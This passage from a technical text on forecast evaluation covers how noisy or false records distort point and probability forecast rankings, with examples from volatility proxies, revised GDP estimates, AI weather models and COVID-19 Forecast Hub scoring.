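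Hoga and Dimitriadis also show that median forecasts are safe to compare in every case only if the proxy has the same distribution as the true outcome, so no weaker condition can replace unbiasedness. A weaker condition is enough for two particular forecasts, because the integral above depends only on F between them. Errors far out in the tails leave the comparison unchanged if they do not alter the share of records below each value between the two forecasts, but moderate noise in every record usually alters that share.

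Symmetric noise is less harmful than skewed noise, but it can still shift the median of a skewed outcome. Suppose true waiting times are exponential with a mean of 1, and the clock adds zero-mean normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean stays at 1, but the median rises from 0.69 to 0.88, so the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is above the true median.

If the outcomes are symmetric too, the ideal forecast still has the lowest expected absolute error, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts may change. Hoga and Dimitriadis simulated one forecast with random errors and another that was always 0.8 too low, choosing the size of the random errors so that both had the same expected absolute error on the true outcomes. When they added symmetric noise with half the variance of the outcomes, the biased forecast's expected absolute error was 0.005 lower than the other's,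 with both at about 1.2. This difference hardly matters in small samples, but in samples of 5,000 to 20,000 forecasts the test found a difference too often, and more so as the sample size increased.

Hoga and Dimitriadis urge "extreme caution" about published comparisons that use absolute error for inflation, GDP growth or volatility. The theorem also applies to training. A model fitted to unbiased but noisy targets can recover the conditional mean but generally not the conditional median.

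In *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, Holzmann and Klar (2022) extend the safe cases to other moments, such as the average fourth power of a return, and to ratios of moments. They use a separate unbiased proxy for each moment instead of putting one proxy in place of the outcome, so their result is consistent with the theorem.

### Noise and gross errors in the same records

Real records often contain both kinds of error. The next table uses the earlier instrument, with exponential readings and a true value of 10, and adds a fault that replaces 1% of the readings with 1,000.

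| Scoring method | Best constant forecast, noise only | Best constant forecast, noise and 1% false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or QLIKE | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Absolute error | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Squared error or QLIKE, readings capped at 50 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Absolute error, averages of ten readings | 9.7 | 10.1 |

The false readings double the forecast that scores best under squared error. They barely change the one that scores best under absolute error, which is 30% too low with or without them. Capping or averaging the readings before scoring brings the best forecast close to 10 in both columns, but each method relies on assumptions.

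Averaging requires several readings of the same true value with largely independent errors. It brings the median of the averages close to their mean, so the choice of loss matters less. It also spreads the effect of the false readings to almost 10% of the averages. With squared error, averaging would leave the second column at 19.9.

### More precise proxies

In finance, the usual better proxy is the realised variance, which is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. Another proxy uses the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, rescaled to be unbiased. Patton calculated how much these proxies reduce the distortion when returns are normally distributed. The last two columns again show multiples of the true variance.

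| Proxy | Standard error, as a share of the true variance | Best forecast, absolute error | Best forecast, squared proportional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 141% | 0.45 | 3.00 |
| High–low range | 64% | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| Realised variance, half-hourly returns | 39% | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Realised variance, five-minute returns | 16% | 0.99 | 1.03 |

These figures assume that the variance is constant within each day and that prices never jump. The distortions were much larger in a more complicated price model. Patton also points out that reliable five-minute data do not exist for most assets.

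A more precise proxy helps even when the loss is robust in his sense. Under the Bregman loss generated by φ, the difference between the scores of forecasts a and b has variance (φ′(a) − φ′(b))² times that of the proxy. In the exponential example, the squared error of the forecast of 10 is lower than that of the forecast of 7 by an average of 9 per reading, and this difference has a standard deviation of 60. Reaching a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 2 therefore takes about 180 days with one reading a day and about 18 days with ten.

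Holzmann and Klar simulated a return series from GARCH, a standard volatility model, and compared 1,000 GARCH forecasts with those of three simpler ARCH models. The table gives the Diebold–Mariano statistics in favour of GARCH. The forecasts are the same in every column.

| Rival model | Squared error, squared daily returns | Squared error, five-minute realised variance | QLIKE, five-minute realised variance |
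|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH(1) | 0.79 | 3.98 | 5.59 |
| ARCH(2) | 1.01 | 3.92 | 5.52 |
| ARCH(7) | 0.98 | 3.51 | 4.39 |

Squared daily returns could not show that GARCH was the correct model. This result comes from a single simulated series, but repeated simulations gave similar results. The gain from using a better proxy was smaller when the short-interval returns were skewed and had heavy tails. On 1,261 days of Bitcoin returns, the better proxy made only a slight difference under squared error but made the forecasts clearly easier to tell apart under QLIKE.

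### Waiting for revised data

Economists cannot measure GDP every five minutes, but they can wait for statistical agencies to revise their estimates as tax returns and other data come in. These revisions are sometimes large. The first three estimates of US growth for the first quarter of 2008 were positive, but the figures available in September 2020 show a decline of almost 2.5%.

Hoga and Dimitriadis tested whether revised figures make it easier to recognise the better of two forecasts. They used growth forecasts for 1985 to 2019 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and from the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare. Forecasts made closer to the quarter being forecast should be better, because the forecasters know more. The table gives p-values for the difference in squared error.

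| Forecasts compared | First GDP estimate | Latest GDP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, one and two quarters ahead | 0.127 | 0.118 |
| Survey, one and four quarters ahead | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| Survey, two and four quarters ahead | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Greenbook, one and two quarters ahead | 0.115 | 0.091 |
| Greenbook, one and four quarters ahead | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| Greenbook, two and four quarters ahead | 0.194 | 0.087 |

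The later forecasts had the lower error every time. The latest estimate gave a lower p-value than the first in all six comparisons, and in six more with a second version of the test. But most of the reductions were small, and no p-value fell below 0.05. "GDP Plus", a series that combines spending and income data and is supposed to be more precise, gave the lowest p-value in only five of 12 comparisons with the latest spending-based and income-based estimates.

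Waiting helps if revisions bring the figures closer to the truth and the agency still measures the same quantity. The comparison also requires unbiased estimates. Hoga and Dimitriadis checked this by testing whether the differences between their six GDP series were predictable. Only two of 75 tests rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Such tests cannot detect a bias that all six series share, but they consider such a bias unlikely because the series are based on different methods.

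### Truncating the proxy before scoring

An unbiased proxy guarantees a correct ranking only on average, and a few extreme values can still decide a short comparison. Wang, An and Zhu (2021), in *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, propose limiting these values in the proxy and then scoring with squared error or QLIKE. Their simplest version caps each squared return. The second averages capped squared returns over the day being forecast and the days after it, with declining weights. The third, which they recommend, replaces that average with a Huber estimate.

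Any cap on a skewed proxy makes it too low on average. Capping the exponential readings at 30 instead of 50 would lower their mean to 9.5. Wang and colleagues raise the cap in proportion to the square root of the number of days scored, because over more days extreme values distort the comparison less and the bias matters relatively more.

Their guarantees require returns with a finite fourth moment, which limits how heavy the tails can be. The versions that use neighbouring days also need a variance that changes slowly. The method is designed for genuine extremes, so a steady share of false records remains a problem. In the exponential example with a cap of 50, raising that share from 1% to 5% moves the best-scoring forecast from 10.3 to 11.9. A forecast of 12 then scores better than the perfect one, and a higher cap would make this worse.

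Wang and colleagues tested the recommended proxy on Bitcoin returns from 2019 and 2020, including a one-day fall of more than 20% in March 2020. They compared a forecast based on a weighted average of past squared returns with a Huber version. Over all 691 days, squared error favoured the Huber forecast and QLIKE favoured the ordinary average, whether or not they truncated the proxy. The rankings differed mainly because the Huber forecasts were too low, which QLIKE penalises heavily. After Wang and colleagues multiplied each forecast by the constant that suited it best, the Huber forecast scored better on both losses.

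Truncation made more difference in comparisons over 180 days, where it made the ranking under squared error more stable. A stable ranking can still be wrong, and nobody knows the true variances. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of cap could favour forecasts that use a similar cap, so a forecaster should try at least one other value.

### Checking the ranking on another proxy

Bregman loss functions keep a comparison of forecasts valid only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to the forecasts. If the record is y + e, where e is the measurement error, the difference in squared error between forecasts a and b contains the term 2e(b − a). This term averages zero for an unbiased proxy, but not if one forecast tends to be high whenever the instrument reads too high. For example, a model trained and scored on the same faulty thermometer scores better if it reproduces the thermometer's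 errors.

The issue arises when meteorologists compare AI weather models with physics-based ones. AI models usually learn from reanalyses, which are gridded reconstructions of past weather. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, warn that scoring forecasts against the same reanalysis unfairly favours the AI models, because the physics-based models were not designed to reproduce it. They suggest using independent observations, or versions of the AI models adapted to the data that physics-based models start from.

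Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI models with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on heat extremes in 2022. They scored the forecasts mainly against the weather estimates that the centre uses to start its own high-resolution forecasts. The AI models did better, and a check against weather station observations confirmed the result.

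When two proxies for the true outcome rank forecasts the same way, the agreement is convincing only if the proxies' errors have different causes. A retailer could rank demand forecasts using till records and again using stock movements, but both would understate demand on days when the shelf was empty. If the two rankings differ, the best place to look for the reason is the days on which the proxies disagree most.

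## Scoring probability forecasts on records with outliers

A hospital that wants enough beds for a bad week needs to know how likely high demand is, as well as how much demand to expect. A probability forecast provides both as a whole distribution or several of its quantiles. The most popular scores for such forecasts extend absolute error and share many of its strengths and weaknesses on records with outliers.

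### Proper scores

Let S(F, y) be the score of a forecast distribution F when the recorded outcome is y, with lower scores being better. The score is proper if, when outcomes follow F, no other forecast has a lower expected score than F, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a strictly proper score, forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the distribution they believe in. But the score is computed from recorded outcomes, so if 1% of the records are false, the forecast with the best expected score gives a 1% probability to the false values.

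The log score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's density. It depends only on the density at the recorded outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The term E|X − y| is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. Used alone, it would be lowest for a forecast that put all the probability on the median. Subtracting ½E|X − X′| lowers the score more for forecasts with more spread and makes the score proper.

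The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss of the forecast's quantiles, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates this average with a limited number of quantiles:

WIS = (1/K) Σ 2ρₖ(y − qₖ),

where q₁, …, q_K are the stated quantiles and ρₖ is the pinball loss at the level of qₖ. Suppose a forecast has quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 at the 25%, 50% and 75% levels, and the outcome is 30. The doubled pinball losses are 15, 20 and 15, so the WIS is 16.7. If all three quantiles were 50, the losses would be 30, 20 and 10, and the WIS would be 20, which is the absolute error. The CRPS of a single-valued forecast is also its absolute error.

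### The effect of one false record

The table shows how three forecast distributions, all centred on 0, score when the recorded outcome is 10 or 100.

| Forecast distribution | CRPS, outcome 10 | CRPS, outcome 100 | Log score, outcome 10 | Log score, outcome 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 9.4 | 99.4 | 50.9 | 5,000.9 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 9.3 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 100.7 |
| Student's t, four degrees of freedom | 9.3 | 99.3 | 9.1 | 20.5 |

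The CRPS grows in proportion to an outlier's distance from the forecast, whatever the forecast's shape. The log score grows with the square of the distance for a normal forecast, linearly for a Laplace forecast, and logarithmically for a t forecast, which has heavier tails. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) use the Laplace case to show that the CRPS is not always less sensitive to outliers than the log score.

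Heavy tails protect a forecast's log score against outliers and worsen it only slightly when there are none. If the outcomes really are standard normal, the t forecast's average log score is only 0.05 worse than that of the correct forecast. It scores better than the normal forecast once more than about one record in 900 is wrongly recorded as 10. But the forecasters choose the tails, so someone comparing their forecasts cannot count on the tails being heavy enough to limit the effect of outliers.

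When comparing forecasts, the difference between their scores matters more than the scores themselves. As y increases, the CRPS of a forecast F changes at the rate 2F(y) − 1, so the difference between the scores of F and G changes at the rate 2(F(y) − G(y)), which approaches zero in the tails. Integrating this rate shows that replacing a true value with any false one changes the difference by at most 2∫|F(x) − G(x)| dx. For single-valued forecasts a and b, this bound equals 2|a − b|, the limit given earlier for absolute error.

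Suppose the true distribution is standard normal, and one forecast matches it while another has twice the spread. Under the CRPS, the wider forecast gets the better average score only if more than about 14% of the records are false and far from zero. Under the log score, 0.9% is enough if the false records have a value of 10, and one in 12,000 is enough if they have a value of 100.

### Why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub chose the WIS

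From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many research teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each forecast of deaths consisted of 23 quantiles. Bracher and colleagues explain that the log score needs a full distribution, and that interpolating between the quantiles would not be enough. When an outcome lies outside the widest interval, which should contain 98% of outcomes, the log score depends entirely on the evaluator's assumptions about the tail. With more than 50 states and territories, this would happen about once a week even for a perfectly calibrated model.

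The other reason for using the weighted interval score (WIS) was robustness. The log score is infinite if a forecast gives the actual outcome zero probability, so FluSight, an earlier influenza forecasting challenge, capped the penalty at 10. The cap made the score improper. The WIS avoids this problem because it doesn't need a cap.

Bracher and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first has a slightly better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because its heavier tail makes 190 slightly more probable. The second has a better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, as given in the 2022 *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues). If the count were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, since its 95% quantile was 128 beds, closer to 190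 than the first forecast's 118. Bracher and colleagues concede that the log score may be more suitable if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

For point forecasts, the Hub chose absolute error, which is in the same units as the WIS and is lowest in expectation when teams report their median. Bracher and colleagues advise caution with the MAPE, partly because it gives a forecast of 2 deaths when 4 occur the same score as a forecast of 200 when 400 occur.

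### Anomalous and revised death counts

The Hub's records contained reporting errors and backlogs. In February 2021, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths. A revision one week later spread these deaths over earlier dates. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) show in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that forecasts made from the unrevised data differed by several orders of magnitude. The Hub had already switched from averaging the teams' forecasts to taking their median at each quantile level, which keeps a few extreme forecasts from distorting the combination.

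Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks. They used the data as of 16 November 2021 and left out counts first published in the preceding two weeks, which were still likely to change. They also left out negative weekly counts, which occurred 11 times when states removed deaths they had reported earlier. Some other anomalies stayed in the data, but the rankings were robust to including or excluding individual outlying or revised counts.

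Other evaluations removed more data. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* dropped every week with zero or negative deaths, although a zero can be correct in a small state. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, removed all values that the Hub's European counterpart had marked as anomalies and any remaining negative values, which together made up about 13% of the records. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* instead repeated its whole evaluation with a second data source, and the overall results seemed robust to the choice of source.

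Testing a method that learns from past scores also requires keeping the original versions of the data. Ray and colleagues warn that weighting models by their scores on revised records gives the combined forecast an advantage it could not have had at the time.

### Large series and rare extremes

The expected CRPS of a correct normal forecast is the forecast's standard deviation divided by √π. Series with large values usually vary more, so they dominate an average CRPS as they dominate an average absolute error. Cramer and colleagues left the national forecasts out of their averages for this reason. In Bolin and Wallin's example of pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm, removing about 20 of the busiest segments halved the average CRPS. Peaks dominate the average in the same way. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US,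 2020–2021* that the WIS of case forecasts was highest at the start of the Omicron wave.

For series that should count equally, Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS, which measures errors relative to the forecast's own spread and remains proper:

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

Bolin and Wallin also propose a robust CRPS, which caps every distance in the CRPS formula at a constant c. This score stays proper because the cap applies to both terms of the formula, whereas capping the absolute errors of point forecasts changes the target. In simulations with 100 observations, adding a large error to one of them made all the scores more likely to favour a wrong model, and capping reduced this effect. But the cap has to be the same for every forecast, so it gives little protection against a false record that is extreme only for a very predictable series. Bolin and Wallin know of no proper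 score that solves this problem.

The CRPS also gives only a small penalty to forecasts that misjudge rare extremes. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) calls it "quite lenient towards extreme mispredictions". Suppose a town has no flood damage in 99% of years and damage of 100 million in the other 1%. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected CRPS is only 0.8% above the best possible, while the expected log score is 25% above it. If the forecaster rules out floods, the expected CRPS is 1% above the best possible and the expected log score is infinite.

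This leniency and the robustness to false records have the same cause. The score depends only on the recorded value, so a real extreme and a typing error with the same value get the same score.

### Scoring on a log scale

Another way to stop large series from dominating is to take logarithms of both the forecasts and the records before computing the CRPS or WIS. Bosse and colleagues show that the score is still proper, because it evaluates a forecast of the logarithm of the outcome. The score then measures relative error and, for an epidemic, how well the forecast captured the growth rate. Taking logarithms of the data does not change the differences between forecasts' log scores, so the log score does not need this step.

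Counts can be zero, so evaluators usually add a constant a before taking the logarithm, which gives log(x + a). The choice of a determines how much a false zero distorts the score. The table gives the absolute error of a correct forecast of 100 when the record is false.

| Scale | 100 recorded as 1,000 | 100 recorded as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 900 | 100 |
| Logarithm, a = 10 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
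| Logarithm, a = 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Logarithm, a = 0.001 | 2.3 | 11.5 |

An extra zero does nine times as much damage as a placeholder in the original units, but half as much on the log scale with a = 1. Log scoring therefore suits records whose erroneous values are mostly too high, but placeholders should be marked as missing first.

Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts from seven models for 32 European countries on the natural and log scales. The log scale spread the scores more evenly across countries. It penalised models more for missing the start of a wave and less for overshooting its peak. The rankings differed considerably between the scales, but the combined forecast came first on both. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* also used the WIS on log-transformed data to score COVID-19 projections for England.

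### Giving the tails more weight

If high outcomes matter most, an evaluator can give them more weight. The WIS stays proper with any non-negative weights on its intervals, as Bracher and colleagues note. The corresponding version of the CRPS is

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx,

where w(x) is a non-negative weight chosen in advance. At each x, the integrand is the squared error of a stated probability, so the score is proper whatever the weights. Setting w to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it scores only the upper tail. This stops ordinary variation from drowning out errors in the tail, but it would not help in the flood example, where the only two outcomes are zero and 100 million.

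Tail weighting gives false records more influence on the score. If correct records are normally distributed and 1% of all records are false and very high, about 31% of the records more than two standard deviations above the mean are false. An evaluator should check the records above the threshold individually. If values above some limit c are impossible, setting w to 0 beyond c limits the effect of false records. This is equivalent to capping both the forecasts and the records at c before scoring. It keeps the score proper, unlike FluSight's cap on the finished score.

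The weights must not depend on the recorded outcome. For example, scoring only the years with a flood would favour a forecaster who predicts a flood every year. Cramer and colleagues similarly warn that judging epidemic models only at turning points may reward models that regularly predict extreme changes.

### Why the median of the scores is not proper

Even with a well-chosen score, a few cases can dominate the average. For all but one of the models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, the average weighted interval score (WIS) was higher than the median. Reporting the median would limit the influence of those cases, but a proper score guarantees only that the true distribution has the best *expected* score, which is estimated by the average over many cases rather than the median.

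The next table shows how much this matters when outcomes are standard normal.

| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Median CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | 0.564 | 0.409 |
| Normal, with a spread 19% too small | 0.570 | 0.401 |
| Either −0.67 or 0.67, with equal probability | 0.636 | 0.337 |

The third forecast has the lowest median CRPS, even though it absurdly gives probability to only two values. Half of all outcomes lie between −0.67 and 0.67, and its CRPS is 0.337 for every one of them. It does badly on the other half, but how badly doesn't affect the median, just as the size of a point forecast's largest errors doesn't affect the MdAE.

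Taking the logarithm of each finished score causes a similar problem. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues of a lognormal outcome with σ = 1, forecasters could improve their expected result by stating a σ of 0.9. Taking logarithms of the data before scoring keeps the score proper and did not create this incentive.

In the US evaluation, a median score would probably have hidden the worst failures of one model, epiforecasts-ensemble1. Its 95% intervals contained 87% of the recorded deaths, about the same share as the baseline's. But after adjustment for forecast difficulty, its average WIS was more than three times the baseline's, probably because of a few enormous misses. Bosse and colleagues left out a few such forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, to show the effect of the log scale more clearly. They say a regular evaluation should usually keep them, because an absurd forecast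 is an error in the model, not in the records.
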